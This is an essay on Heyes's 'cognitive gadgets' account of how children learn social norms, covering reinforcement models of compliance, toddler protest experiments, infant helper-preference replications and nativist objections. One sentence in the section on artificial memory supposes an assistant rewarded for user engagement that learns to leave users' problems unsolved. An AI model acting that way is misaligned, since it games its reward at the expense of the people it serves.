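Remembering the order of events gives an animal much more to learn. If six kinds of event can occur, an animal that responds only to the latest one has six situations to learn about. An animal that distinguishes every ordered run of four has up to 1,296, most of them useless. Lind and Jon-And suggest that this kind of burden may have kept other animals from evolving language and thinking. A long childhood among people who demonstrate sequences worth copying would make the burden easier to manage.

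Some norms depend on order, such as asking for a toy before taking it. Children also care about who hit first. But a child can learn to share or to stop shouting by linking one action to one reaction, which other animals can also do. Accurate memory for order is therefore probably less important for early compliance than for language, and for the understanding of norms that Heyes thinks children gain by using language in conversation.

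### Whether culture builds executive functions

Senne Braem and Bernhard Hommel argue in their commentary *Executive functions are cognitive gadgets* (2019) that Heyes's genetic starter kit includes some products of culture. Heyes argues that people learn to imitate, citing as evidence that training can strengthen or reverse imitation and that the skill transfers poorly from one part of the body to another. Braem and Hommel find the same features in executive functions. People usually prefer repeating a task to switching, but rewarding them for switching can remove the preference. "Brain training" improves performance on the practised task but rarely on others.

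They also cite differences linked to upbringing. Parenting affects how executive functions develop, and young East Asian children often outperform Western children on tests of them. People in rich, schooled societies do not always do best. In one set of studies, semi-nomadic adults in Namibia and baboons were both better than North American adults at switching from a familiar strategy to a more efficient one. Schooling itself appears to have an effect. Garvin Brod and colleagues reported in 2017 that children who had just started school improved more in cognitive control over the year than children of nearly the same age who had missed the cut-off date.

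If culture builds executive functions, a child cannot need them to start learning from culture. In *Cognition blindness and cognitive gadgets*, Heyes (2019) largely conceded the point, and found it plausible that any human advantage in these functions comes from genetic changes to associative learning, together with social experience. Her one immediate reservation was how wild animals, which also have executive functions, could get enough of the right social interaction to develop them.

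The concession seems reasonable, though the evidence does not require it. Exercise strengthens muscles, but people still inherit muscles, so improvement through training is little evidence of where an ability came from. Executive functions are heritable in twin studies, but as with looking at faces, heritability concerns differences between people, not what the species inherits. Braem and Hommel suggest that the genes involved may affect the dopamine system, on which associative learning also depends. Comparing children with young apes at several ages would help show how early the species diverge.

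Moving executive functions out of the kit makes it smaller but makes it harder to explain how children start learning. A toddler needs some self-control to learn from adults, yet on this view she gets much of her self-control from them. Adults can start the process by helping her control herself, for instance by holding her hand back from the cake or reminding her whose turn it is. Waiting one's turn is also a norm, so learning norms may be one way children learn self-control.

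### Memory in artificial systems

Larger memory and faster learning are the easiest part of the kit to give a machine. Lind and colleagues mention that a program can remember sequences faithfully by storing every move of a chess game. *Opening the black box of language acquisition* (2024) treats associative learning as fundamental to large language models, and suggests that these models, like humans but unlike other animals, may be able to represent order precisely. Engineers can make a system learn and retain more by giving it more data, memory and computing power, without first settling which capacities evolution enlarged in humans.

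Better memory and faster learning don't determine what the system will want. Suppose two assistants have the same excellent memory, but one is rewarded when its users solve their problems and the other when its users keep talking to it. Each will get better at earning its reward, and the second may learn to leave problems unsolved.

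## How learning is supposed to turn the kit into norm-following

A newborn with the whole kit would still follow no norms. On Heyes's account, children first come to conform to norms through general processes that are implicit, meaning fast and automatic, and from middle childhood conversation adds explicit thinking about rules, which is slow and deliberate.

### Learning to comply

Adults attach more moral weight to giving than to reaching, but Heyes thinks toddlers learn both in the same way. A toddler learns to treat many different movements as reaching and many others as giving. She finds that reaching gets her toys and that giving often gets her hugs.

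She can also learn by watching. If she has often eaten while others ate, or been upset while others were upset, the sight of other people's actions takes on some of the value of her own experiences. When she sees her brother hand over a toy and get a hug, she becomes more likely to hand one over herself. Rats and birds also learn from each other this way.

Learning from approval and disapproval has practical advantages over learning from other consequences. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* gives the example of a poisonous mushroom, which may kill a child who learns about it by eating it, whereas a scolding only upsets her. Approval and disapproval also come immediately. A farmer whose crop fails cannot easily tell whether his technique, the seed or the weather was to blame, but someone who knows better can frown while he is planting. The paper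 acknowledges that this works only if the people frowning have interests fairly close to the learner's, as parents usually do.

Heyes's main example is a child in Victorian society who learns to stand whenever an adult comes into the room. Let V be the reward a girl expects from standing, starting at 0. Each time she stands, the adult smiles (r = 1) or takes no notice (r = 0), and her expectation changes by this rule:

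V ← V + α(r − V)

This is the learning rule from Triesch's gaze-following model without the term for later rewards. If the learning rate α is 0.2, the first smile raises V to 0.2. The second raises it by a fifth of the remaining gap, to 0.36. After ten smiles V is about 0.89, and the girl stands readily.

### When the approval stops

Suppose she then goes to live with relatives who don't care whether she stands. Now r is 0, and V loses a fifth of its value on each trial. After ten unrewarded trials V is about 0.10, so she has lost nearly all of what she learned. People who comply with norms when nobody is watching do not seem to unlearn them this way, and Heyes needs to explain why they keep complying.

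Heyes's simplest answer is habit. After enough repetition, the adult's arrival may directly trigger the girl to stand, whatever reward she expects, so the fall in V no longer matters. Heyes suggests that Victorian children would have found it hard to stop standing up even if told to. Similarly, after long training, rats may go on pressing a lever for food they no longer want. The evidence in people is weaker. In a 2022 study across four laboratories, Eva Pool and colleagues reported that extra training had no overall effect on how habitual people's responses became.

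Heyes's other answer is conditioned reinforcement. The sensations of getting up have regularly come with smiles, so in that setting they become pleasant in themselves, and the girl enjoys standing for its own sake. This matters because Sripada and Stich took intrinsic motives as a sign of innate machinery. Heyes cites research on animals that work for food even when they could get the same food without working. But the work still brings them food, so the research doesn't show that an action can stay pleasant once all outside rewards have stopped.

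The equation suggests it can't, at least not for long. Suppose the pleasure of standing has also reached 0.89 and replaces r once the smiles stop. V then falls more slowly. But the pleasure got its value from the smiles, and by the same rule it loses a fifth of that value each time it occurs without a smile.

| What follows standing, after the first ten smiles | V after 10 more trials | V after 20 more trials |
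|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Only the learned pleasure of standing | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| A smile one time in four (average result) | 0.32 | 0.26 |

Learned pleasure delays the decline, whereas an occasional smile stops it, and V then fluctuates around 0.25. Most children get an occasional smile for good manners, so this may be enough to maintain much everyday compliance. It explains compliance when no one is watching only if the child fails to distinguish those occasions from watched ones. Heyes describes human learning as closely tied to context, which makes such a failure less likely because it should help a child learn that good manners never earn a smile when no one is watching.

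Real learning is more durable than this equation implies. Animals that have stopped responding often start again after a rest, so they must have kept something of what they learned. They also keep responding longer after rewards stop if the rewards were irregular, which the equation does not predict. So a real girl would probably go on standing longer than the table suggests. To find out how much longer, researchers could use smiles to teach children an arbitrary courtesy, then stop smiling and film what the children do when they think they are alone.

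The same problem arises for the smile. *The Role of Social Reinforcement* favours the view that children learn to like approval, and suggests that this learning starts in the womb, where a mother's moods affect the fetus through stress hormones and other chemicals. If approval's value is learned, it should slowly fade for people who no longer depend on approval. But wealthy adults, who can buy most of what they need, still seem to care a good deal about what others think of them. Either approval still brings them enough benefits to maintain its value, or part of that value was never learned.

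### Disagreement as a lost reward

In several experiments, adults rated faces or pieces of music and then heard how other people had rated them. According to Heyes, agreement activates the brain's reward system, as food and money do, and disagreement activates areas that process punishment, as electric shocks do. In a 2009 study of this kind, Vasily Klucharev and colleagues found that disagreement with the group produced a signal like the one that follows a worse-than-expected outcome, which the equation represents as a negative r − V. The stronger the signal, the more people later moved their ratings towards the group's.

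Drugs provide another way to compare learning from people with other learning. In 2022 Alicia Rybicki and colleagues gave 43 people haloperidol, which blocks one type of dopamine receptor, and had them learn simultaneously from other people's choices and from their own experience of which box paid out. The drug affected learning from whichever source was the main one in the task, whether or not it was social, as one would expect if both kinds of learning used the same brain chemistry.

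These results support Heyes's claim that general reward learning can make people conform. They are weaker evidence about norms, because nobody had told the participants that they ought to agree about a face. The participants were also adults, who had had decades to learn that disagreement causes trouble, so the results cannot show whether disagreement was unpleasant from the start. The results are also compatible with nativism, since an innate norm system might well motivate people through the ordinary reward system.

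Vogel and Lockwood (2023), in *Normative Processing Needs Multiple Levels of Explanation*, add that "domain-general" can describe either an algorithm, such as the updating of V, or the brain tissue that carries it out. They argue that people use the same algorithm to learn about social and non-social rewards, but that it runs in partly separate brain areas.

Their clearest example comes from macaques. Each monkey learned that one picture brought juice to itself, another brought juice to a second monkey, and a third brought juice to neither. The monkeys came to prefer rewarding the other monkey over rewarding neither. Researchers then damaged the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. The monkeys kept this preference for the pictures they knew but could not learn it for new ones, although they still learned normally about juice for themselves. Vogel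 and Lockwood describe this as a failure to learn new norms. That is a loose use of "norm", since no group was approving or disapproving of the monkeys' choices.

Heyes cites the poor general learning of people with psychopathy as evidence that general learning matters for norms. Vogel and Lockwood complicate this argument. They report that when experimenters measure social and non-social learning separately, people with stronger psychopathic traits are worse at learning how to benefit others or follow their advice, but not at tracking non-social rewards.

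In *Rethinking Norm Psychology in Good Company*, Heyes accepted the distinction and explained that she had meant the algorithm. She expects learning about norms to happen in whichever brain regions have easy access to information about other people. This reply is reasonable, because a separate brain area need not be inherited. Skilled readers, for example, develop one for print. But the monkeys had no culture of generosity to learn from, so they probably inherited some of the wiring that carries information about another animal's rewards to the learning system. That is compatible with Heyes's view, since monkeys share the wiring, but her short list of human differences leaves out this part of the kit.

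### Enforcing what is familiar

Explaining why people comply with norms does not explain why they enforce them. Heyes thinks early enforcement is very simple. People and other animals tend to like things they have met before (the mere exposure effect) and to find unexpected events unpleasantly arousing. Because approved behaviour is usually common, a child who sees it feels good and is friendlier to the person doing it. When she sees something strange, she feels bad and is less friendly. Her reactions reward people who follow the norm and punish people who break it, even though she doesn't classify norm-breaking as wrong or intend to punish anyone.

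Bad moods make people harsher. In one experiment that Heyes cites, people who had watched a cheerful video gave more and punished less than people who had watched one that made them angry, although the videos had nothing to do with the task. Humans and many other animals also become more aggressive when in pain or too hot. These findings link feeling bad to hostility, but they don't show that unfamiliarity makes people feel bad.

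That link is doubtful in young children, who often enjoy novelty. The newborns in Floccia's experiments sucked more when doing so brought them varied sounds, and toddlers laugh at a father who puts a saucepan on his head. Heyes says only that surprise is typically aversive, so she needs to specify when it is and when it isn't. Her account also has difficulty explaining why people object to familiar wrongs. A girl whose brother teases the cat every afternoon will expect him to do it, but may still object. Heyes could answer that the girl has learned to find the cat's distress unpleasant, but then her enforcement of the norm doesn't depend on how familiar the behaviour is.

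Children also learn to enforce norms because it works. A toddler can discover that blocking someone's way or shouting "Stop!" ends something she dislikes. A watching adult may also smile at her if they think the other person was misbehaving.

One finding favours this piecemeal account over Sripada and Stich's. People who have lived or played under institutions that effectively punish stinginess give more in later economic games, but they are no more likely to punish others for giving little. If a single stored rule produced both the motive to comply and the motive to punish, the two should rise together, but they need not if people learn each behaviour from its own consequences. The finding is not decisive, because people used to effective institutions may think that punishing is someone else's job.

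### Why toddlers protest

The best evidence that young children grasp norms as norms comes from experiments in which they correct a puppet. In *The Sources of Normativity* (Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello, 2008), an experimenter taught two- and three-year-olds a simple made-up game. After the children had played for a while, a puppet asked to join in and then made a mistake. In a control condition, the puppet performed the same action in a context where it broke no rule of the game.

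Both age groups objected to the action or corrected it more often when it was a mistake. *Young children’s creation and transmission of social norms* reports that three-year-olds and, "to some extent", two-year-olds protested in normative language. The rules were for a pointless game, so the children cannot have been objecting to harm. In *Young children’s protest*, Brandl, Esken and colleagues (2015) say this research suggests that children can understand norms quite independently of morality.

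The children in that experiment had heard an adult explain how the game went. In 2016 Marco Schmidt and colleagues had three-year-olds watch an adult do something with an object once, without any comment on how it ought to be done. The children still protested when a puppet later used the object differently. The researchers called this "promiscuous normativity", meaning that children see norms even where there are none. By 2019 they had also reported that 18-month-olds correct people who do not act as an adult did.

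On the richer reading, these children have inferred a rule and think it applies to everyone. *The emergence of human prosociality* argues that people may follow a norm only to avoid punishment, but that an unaffected onlooker who enforces it must care about how the group does things.

Heyes explains the same behaviour without appealing to rules. The puppet's action surprises the child, which is unpleasant. Adults have often rewarded her for copying them, so she also expects something pleasant when the adult's action is repeated, and the puppet denies her that by acting differently. The child says "no" or "must" because those words work. Heyes adds that a single action by a single adult is not evidence of a norm, so if the children are applying a concept of norms, they are applying it badly.

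That last argument also counts against the familiarity explanation, because a single action creates very little familiarity. Heyes answers that the children had seen it only seconds or minutes before. The control condition in Rakoczy and colleagues' experiment is harder for her to explain. Children protested less at the same movement when it was not a mistake, so they cannot have been reacting only to an unfamiliar movement. She would have to say that they had learned to expect particular movements in a particular game. Her account allows this, but it brings her explanation closer to saying that they had learned a rule.

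Heyes proposed three ways to separate the readings:

- Show children the "right" and "wrong" actions equally often beforehand. If surprise drives protest, it should decline.
- Reward children beforehand for doing the opposite of what an adult does. If learned reward drives protest, they should now object when the puppet copies the adult.
- Reward children for copying people they would not normally copy, such as younger children, members of another group or someone careless. If copying comes from general learning, they should pick this up easily.

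If children start with rules or an inherited drive to do as their group does, none of these should make much difference. When Heyes proposed these experiments, nobody had run them for this purpose. In her reply to critics, she accepted that many existing studies control for how regular and familiar the actions are, but objected that researchers had designed them to confirm one theory rather than to test two against each other.

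A later experiment comes closer to a direct comparison. In *Young children conform more to norms than to preferences*, Li, Britvan and Tomasello (2021) asked 104 children aged three and a half to help set up a tea party. Each child chose items, then heard an adult or another child recommend different ones, either as the conventional choice or as a personal preference. Children gave up their own choice more often when they heard that the other item was conventional. Familiarity can't easily explain this, because both kinds of recommendation drew attention to the other item. Obedience to adults can't explain it either, because it happened even when the speaker was a child. But Heyes could say that by this age children have learned that hearing what people do, from anyone, is a better guide to approval than hearing what one person likes. Her reversal test would be harder for either side to explain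 away.

### Whether infants prefer helpers

If babies judged others' conduct before they could have learned to, that would count against Heyes more than anything a three-year-old says. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom reported that babies do this. Infants of 6 and 10 months watched a wooden shape with eyes try to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. Most infants then reached for the helper. They also preferred the helper to a neutral character, and a neutral character to the hinderer. The researchers concluded that the ability to evaluate others is innate.

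*Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* offered a simpler explanation, that infants may have been responding to conspicuous events they associated with the two characters. The climber collided with the hinderer, and it bounced up and down after the helper got it to the top. When the climber bounced at the bottom of the hill instead, infants tended to choose the hinderer. Hamlin replied in 2015 that the climber's eyes in these displays had not been fixed on the summit, so infants may not have understood what it wanted.

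Later experiments made it uncertain whether infants prefer helpers at all. *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone, 2020) repeated the experiment with animated video and detailed advice from Hamlin, and 16 of 32 infants chose the helper. *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (Kelsey Lucca and colleagues, 2025) reported a much larger attempt in 37 laboratories, which tested 1,018 infants and included 567 in the analysis, aged between five and a half and ten and a half months. About 49 percent chose the helper. In a comparison condition, where the characters pushed an inanimate object, about 56 percent chose the one that had pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance.

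Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, got a positive result with a different story and a different measure. In videos that infants watched at home, a toy bear dropped its ball, and one rabbit always gave the ball back while another always ran off with it. When both rabbits appeared together, 22 of 24 infants looked longer at the helper, for an average of 10.1 seconds against 6.6. The preference weakened when one rabbit was slightly inconsistent, though still much more consistent than real caregivers are. When that rabbit acted out of character once in five times, only 27 of 48 infants looked longer at the more helpful one, and infants gave no clear sign of noticing the change.

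The results do not contradict each other, because looking at a rabbit is easier than reaching for a toy, and 11-month-olds are older than nearly all the infants in the larger study. *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, which reviews a decade of such collaborations, warns that infant methods have limits that bigger samples cannot fix. Association could also explain the new result, since every scene with the helper ended with the bear happily holding its ball.

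The large replication most weakens the case for moral nativism, because infants' choice of helpers was nativists' best-known evidence of moral judgement before much learning. It matters less to Sripada and Stich, whose proposed mechanism depends on learning which behaviour the local group approves of. It also weakens part of Heyes's argument. She had accepted the preference as real, and cited brain recordings and a computer simulation to argue that ordinary learning produces it. If young infants have no such preference, the recordings and simulation do little to explain how children acquire norms. But her theory never required babies to like helpers, and a preference that appeared only towards the end of the first year would fit it well.

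None of these experiments tests norms directly, because infants might like helping whether or not anyone approves of it. *Preverbal infants' understanding of social norms* argues that the critical question is whether infants connect conformity with approval when the action is new and arbitrary. Suppose the members of a group all tap their heads. An infant who expected them to smile at a member who does the same, and to frown at one who taps her knee instead, would be much closer to understanding a norm.

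### Learning rules from conversation

In the next step of Heyes's account, the child moves from responding to what people do to representing what they expect. A boy who shares his toys because sharing makes people smile begins to see that they smile because they expected him to share. He hears adults say what is and isn't allowed, and learns to reason with such statements himself. Heyes thinks children build this ability from reasoning and mindreading, in a mixture that differs between cultures. Japanese children, for example, are more likely than European and North American children to explain what someone will do by citing the situation or a rule rather than the person's beliefs.

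Several findings suggest that conversation and culture help:

- Children in China reward people who have been kind to others from about the age of three, and children in Germany from about five.
- Parents who use more words like "must" and "should" have children who use more of them.
- Six-year-olds usually miss the moral of a story, but can find it if they explain the story to an adult.
- Between the ages of 10 and 15, moral reasoning develops further in children whose parents and friends ask for their opinions and check that they have understood them.
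- From childhood to old age, scores on tests of moral reasoning rise with years of schooling.

Most of these findings are correlations. Parents who talk more about duties also pass on their genes, and people who reason well tend to stay longer in school. The story experiment is stronger evidence because the researchers decided which children would explain the story, but it shows that explaining helps a child use an ability, not that conversation created it. Nativists also expect culture to affect when and how an inherited system appears. Conversation probably improves explicit thinking about norms, but the evidence doesn't show that a child needs nothing more specialised to start with.

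Heyes thinks explicit rules also change what a child feels. Before a girl learns the rules, she may feel uneasy without knowing why when she fails to help, and irritated when someone else does. Once she knows that people are supposed to help, she can interpret the unease as guilt or shame and the irritation as indignation. Heyes draws on the theory that people construct emotions by applying learned concepts to raw feelings, which vary only in how good or bad and how strong they are.

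In Heyes's account, guilt can also keep the girl standing after the smiles have stopped. If staying seated makes her feel guilt worth −0.5, standing remains the better choice even when V has fallen to zero, and she can feel that guilt when nobody is watching. By the same learning rule, the guilt should fade if she often stayed seated and nothing bad followed. But if she always stands, she never learns that nothing bad would follow, much as someone who avoids all dogs after one bite never learns that most are harmless.

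Explicit beliefs may also make people learn less from experience. In a 2005 experiment by Mauricio Delgado and colleagues, adults played a trust game with partners whose moral character they had read about. All the partners returned money equally often, yet people kept trusting the "good" one more, and their brains' reward areas responded less to what that partner did. If knowing a rule had a similar effect on the girl, and cut her learning rate from 0.2 to 0.02 once the smiles stopped, V would still be about 0.73 after ten unrewarded trials. Nobody has established that rules of conduct have this effect, since the players' beliefs were about a person, not about what they themselves ought to do. If rules do have it, unwatched compliance would depend heavily on what adults tell children, and a child who had learned only from smiles and frowns should give up a courtesy sooner than one who had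 also heard the reason for it.

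## Whether the kit is sufficient, premise by premise

Even if general learning works as Heyes describes, children may also inherit something she has left out. Her case that the kit is enough depends on four premises:

1. The only genetic differences from other apes that matter for norms are the items in the kit.
2. Children's surroundings contain enough information about norms.
3. General learning can extract this information in the time children take.
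4. Genetic evolution has not since added mechanisms specialised for norms.

If all four are true, the kit and culture together are enough to make a norm-follower.

The argument needs more than premises 2 and 3, even though together they imply that a child with only the kit could learn norms. Nearly all the evidence for them comes from ordinary children, and if those children inherit more than the kit, their success doesn't show that the kit would have been enough.

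### Premise 1: children inherit only the kit

This premise claims more than Heyes does. Heyes (2019) wrote in *Testing cognitive gadgets* that she had never offered the kit as a complete list. She was open to adding other motives, attentional biases and general abilities, and was interested in a suggestion that people inherit a psychological counterpart of the blush. But evidence that people inherit specific predispositions to develop domain-specific mechanisms would change her account.

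This openness makes the kit harder to refute, because if a critic finds a missing drive, it may simply be added to the list. It also obscures what Heyes thinks is sufficient. For example, an inborn tendency to feel embarrassed by criticism might explain much of why people follow norms. But as far as anyone knows, only humans blush, so it would be hard to describe this tendency as an ordinary ape trait made slightly stronger.

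Schmidt and colleagues think children start with something richer than the kit but not specific to norms. They can accept that children begin with general processes and that culture supplies explicit rules, but they reject the claim that the early processes only track how often people do things and what happens next. Even ordinary action involves a standard, they argue, because someone who tries to open a jar can succeed or fail. A toddler who understands this already has a simple idea of getting something right. They cite Jerome Kagan's 1981 work on how children in their second year begin to notice when an object falls short of a standard, such as when a toy is broken.

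The richest part of their proposal is shared intentionality, the capacity to share goals and attention that Tomasello emphasises. *Exploring shared intentionality* (Persson, Sauciuc and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard view of it as a recent human adaptation with no precursors in other apes, though researchers dispute what it includes. A child with this capacity can think of a game as something "we" are playing, and of a wrong move as spoiling it for us. It would also help her hold a conversation or carry one end of a table, so it isn't a mechanism specifically for norms. But a capacity without precursors in other apes isn't Small Ordinary either.

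If Schmidt and his colleagues are right, premise 1 is false, but their view counts just as much against Sripada and Stich's innate norm system. The best evidence for their view is that young children protest selectively. In pretend games, for instance, they take account of whether an odd use of an object is correct within the pretence, which familiarity alone can't explain.

Heyes objects that researchers designed these studies to confirm one theory, not to test two against each other. The objection is fair, but it applies to her own account too, because she explains many of the same results after the fact.

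Ryan Nichols and colleagues complain that Heyes neglects joint attention, in which two people attend to something together and both know it. Heyes thinks biases towards faces and voices help children construct this ability. Triesch's simulated infant partly supports her view, because it learned to follow a caregiver's gaze from simple parts. But the program did not represent that both were looking at the same toy. It is still an open question whether children get from following a gaze to sharing attention by ordinary learning, and premise 1 depends on the answer.

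### Carruthers's objections

In *Cognitive instincts versus cognitive gadgets*, Roige and Carruthers (2019) criticise Heyes from the nativist side, objecting to the choice she poses between gadgets and instincts. They argue that nativists usually propose a learning system that genes specify only in part and that experience completes. If so, evidence that children learn about norms from conversation would count no more against nativism than evidence that children learn French or Japanese.

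Heyes agreed that a theory of this kind could accommodate all her evidence, but she gives more weight to theories that predict new results. She also accused her critics of trusting headlines, because they had relied on a study reporting that newborn macaques imitate facial gestures. The monkeys smacked their lips more after seeing a person do so than after seeing a rotating disc. But the experimenters tested only one gesture, and lip-smacking is a friendly signal, so monkeys taken from their mothers at birth may have been trying to keep the person's attention. To detect imitation, researchers must test at least two gestures and show that each one prompts its own copy.

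Roige and Carruthers also argued that children learn to imitate, talk and read minds early and easily, whereas learning to read print takes years of instruction. Heyes suspects that enjoyment hides the effort of learning the first three skills, and that people overestimate how good most adults become at them. In one test of mindreading, people watch a film and answer multiple-choice questions about what the characters think and feel. Typical adults got between 40 and 93 percent right. This range suggests that mindreading skill is as uneven as literacy, but it doesn't show that the skill comes from culture, because adults also differ a good deal in height, mostly for genetic reasons.

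If children have a partly specified system for learning norms, they should learn norms more easily than other regularities of equal complexity. Experimenters could teach one group of children that blue blocks go in the round box because that is how people here do it, and another group that blue blocks make the round box light up, while matching the number of examples, the rewards and the amount of talk. If children learned the norm faster, or generalised it more readily to new people, that would be some evidence for a specialised system. But three-year-olds have already had a lot of practice with norms, so the youngest children would provide the best test.

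Carruthers makes a broader case in *Innateness in Mind*. He uses "innate" to mean "unlearned" and looks for three kinds of evidence together: evolution would be likely to favour the trait, it appears reliably across human societies, and infants show it with little or no chance to learn it. He argues that specialised learning systems are common even in simple animals. A Saharan desert ant, for example, wanders over bare ground until it finds food, then heads straight for its nest. It tracks its direction and distance from home using the sun's position and an estimate of its steps. Strengthening associations would not easily produce this ability.

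Carruthers also points out that animals need no more pairings to learn the connection between a signal and food when the delay between them is longer, provided the time between trials increases in proportion. This is a problem for simple theories of association, but less of one for Heyes, who does not commit herself to any particular model of learning. A learning process can be sensitive to timing and still treat norms like everything else. The ant is a bigger problem for her, because it makes it less safe to assume by default that learning is general.

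Carruthers proposes that humans have innate biases about whom to learn from, emotional learning that quickly picks up a culture's values, and perhaps inborn tendencies to stereotype groups and favour their own. He calls the result a "culture-enabling nature". Heyes could accept some of this, since she has said that inherited predispositions to think about groups in particular ways would not threaten her view that culture builds explicit norm psychology. But these predispositions would still be additions to the kit, and someone who left them out would not be reproducing what children have.

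### Chimpanzees raised in human homes

Raising an ape in a human family tests whether culture alone can make it much like a human child. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took in Gua, a seven-month-old chimpanzee, and raised her for nine months alongside their ten-month-old son, Donald. They treated the two as similarly as they could. Gua was more obedient than Donald in some ways, and after a scolding she would try to kiss the adult who had scolded her. But she never learned to speak, and Donald began to copy the barks she made at food.

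Keith and Catherine Hayes raised another chimpanzee, Viki, from soon after her birth in 1947 until her death in 1954. After long training, in which they shaped her lips by hand, she could say about four words. She also learned to copy new actions when someone said "Do this", but only after practice, which fits Heyes's view that imitation comes from experience.

Both homes contained plenty of information about norms and language, so the apes' failure to become like children shows that some genetic difference matters. It doesn't show whether that difference is small, because a chimpanzee that lacked only a stronger desire for approval might fail as completely as one that lacked a whole norm system.

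Viki barely spoke, but weak interest in approval is unlikely to be the main reason, because her trainers rewarded her with food. Poor control of the voice is a better explanation, and it has little to do with norms. Gua's obedience suggests that an ape can learn to comply for rewards without the human kit. If so, the kit must mainly affect how much a child learns and how far she gets beyond complying for rewards. Neither family systematically tested whether its chimpanzee obeyed when alone or corrected anyone else. These conclusions are tentative because there were only two animals, and one of them had spent her first months with other chimpanzees.

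### Premise 2: the surroundings contain enough information

Gerrans (2023), in *Cecelia Heyes's Cognitive Gadgets*, explains that poverty-of-the-stimulus arguments concern time as well as information. A general learner might fail because the evidence isn't there, or because it couldn't work through it as fast as children do. Premise 2 addresses the lack of evidence, and premise 3 addresses the learner's speed.

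Heyes tests for wealth or poverty of the stimulus by comparing people's abilities with their opportunities to learn them. The table applies her four comparisons to the idea that some things are required.

| Comparison | Result that would point to genes | Result that would point to learning |
|---|---|---|
| Between ages | Children grasp the idea before they have had evidence for it | They grasp it only after suitable experience |
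| Within a society | Children understand it equally well however much their families talk about it | Understanding varies with family talk |
| Between societies | The idea appears at the same age and in the same form everywhere | Age and form vary with local practices |
| Between species | An ape with the same experience never grasps it | The ape grasps it too |

A result in the last column could reflect either culture or a child's own discoveries. Heyes attributes it to culture if the child could only have got the information from people who already had it, for instance through conversation.

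Children may be surrounded by examples of particular norms and still get little evidence about what a norm is. Nativists agree that children get plenty of information about which norms their group has. Heyes's account also requires that children can learn that a rule differs from a habit or a threat.

Children get plenty of information about particular norms, at least in the homes that psychologists have observed most. The psychologist Martin Hoffman estimated from such observations that parents press children between two and ten to change their behaviour about 50 times a day, or more than 15,000 times a year. Heyes adds that, outside the laboratory, adults teach infants to share and help, and children practise both in play. Adults also convey attitudes unintentionally. When Western parents talk through a picture book with their children, they mention fairness more often when explaining why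 members of one's own group deserve help than when explaining why outsiders do.

Evidence about the idea of a norm is thinner. Children who often hear "must" and "should" tend to use such words themselves, but a child could take "You must share" to mean only that someone will be cross if she doesn't. Differences between societies suggest that some of the understanding a child needs depends on experience. On Nguna Island in Vanuatu, 38 percent of children aged 12 to 14 failed a test of predicting the actions of someone with a false belief, which children in the United States usually pass at four or five. The island children may have found the test strange, or may think about behaviour more in terms of rules and situations than of beliefs. The second possibility would fit Heyes's claim that cultures build explicit norm psychology from different mixtures of parts.

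Societies also differ in how strict their norms are. "Tight" cultures, such as those of India and Japan, have many norms and tolerate little deviation, while "loose" cultures, such as that of the Netherlands, have fewer and weaker norms. Researchers could use this difference to test the premise. If exposure drives understanding, children in tight cultures should learn to distinguish what is required from what is merely usual sooner, after controlling for schooling and language. This result would not refute nativism, because an innate system could also respond to richer input, but Heyes's account would look weaker if no difference appeared.

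### Premise 3: general learning is fast enough

If ten reactions were enough to establish a habit, as in the example of the girl who learns to stand, 15,000 reactions a year could in principle establish 1,500 habits. Early compliance therefore doesn't obviously need special machinery. Distinctions that adults rarely state are harder to account for. Most people think dropping litter breaks a rule and walking past someone else's litter doesn't, but few parents explain this.

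Shaun Nichols and his colleagues showed how a general learner could work it out. Suppose a girl has heard that people broke a rule on five occasions, each time by dropping something. She is considering two versions of the rule. The narrow one forbids dropping litter, and people can break it in four ways, such as dropping paper or dropping peel. The broad one requires people to make sure there is no litter, and they can break it in the same four ways or in four others, such as leaving paper where someone else dropped it. If every way of breaking the rule is equally likely to come up, the evidence favours the narrow version by:

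(1/4)⁵ ÷ (1/8)⁵ = 2⁵ = 32

If the broad version were right, at least one of the five cases would probably have involved someone leaving litter, so the learner can draw a conclusion from what adults never mention. Nichols and his colleagues found that adults reason in roughly this way when they learn new rules, and that the violations parents mention to young children are overwhelmingly things the child has done.

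A few examples can therefore be enough, which supports general learning and weakens the claim that children don't have enough time to learn such rules. But the calculation doesn't support the kit, because it assumes that the girl already has both versions of the rule in mind and can tell doing something from letting it happen. She needs concepts of agent, intention and cause, which Nichols accepts as inherited and Heyes would prefer to explain as learned.

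It also shows only that learning could produce norm-following, which leaves open whether it does. Heyes acknowledges this, saying that models show "how possibly" children might learn norms, while only data can show how they actually do.

Most of the data come from comparisons of children who differ in both genes and experience. Studies of adopted children would help separate the two. If these children's understanding of norms varied with how much their adoptive parents discussed norms, shared genes could not explain the link. Researchers could also teach randomly chosen parents to discuss the reasons for rules, then compare their children with those of other parents. A lasting gain in understanding would show that conversation matters, but not that the children started with only the kit.

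Some eighteen-month-olds correct a person who doesn't do something the way an adult did it. They have had far fewer lessons than three-year-olds and understand much less of what people say to them. Heyes can say that they are reacting to broken expectations. If later experiments ruled that out, general learning would have only a few months to produce something like a rule.

### Premise 4: evolution added nothing later

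Culture can change which genes spread. After people began to keep dairy animals, variants of a gene that let adults digest milk spread through several populations. Something similar might have happened with norms. Children may at first have learned to follow norms entirely by general means. If those who needed fewer lessons avoided more punishment and found more partners, genes that reduced the lessons needed would have spread, and a gadget would gradually have become an instinct, a process called Baldwinisation.

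A simulation published by Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan in 1987 shows why this can happen and why it may stop early. Each simulated animal had 20 switches, and only one combination was useful. Genes set some switches correctly and some incorrectly, and left others for the animal to set by guessing, with up to 1,000 tries. An animal that found the combination with n tries to spare had offspring in proportion to 1 + 19n/1000. The table gives the averages for animals whose genes correctly set every switch that wasn't left to guessing.

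| Switches left to learning | Average relative number of offspring |
|---|---|
| 10 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 19.4 |
| 0 | 20.0 |

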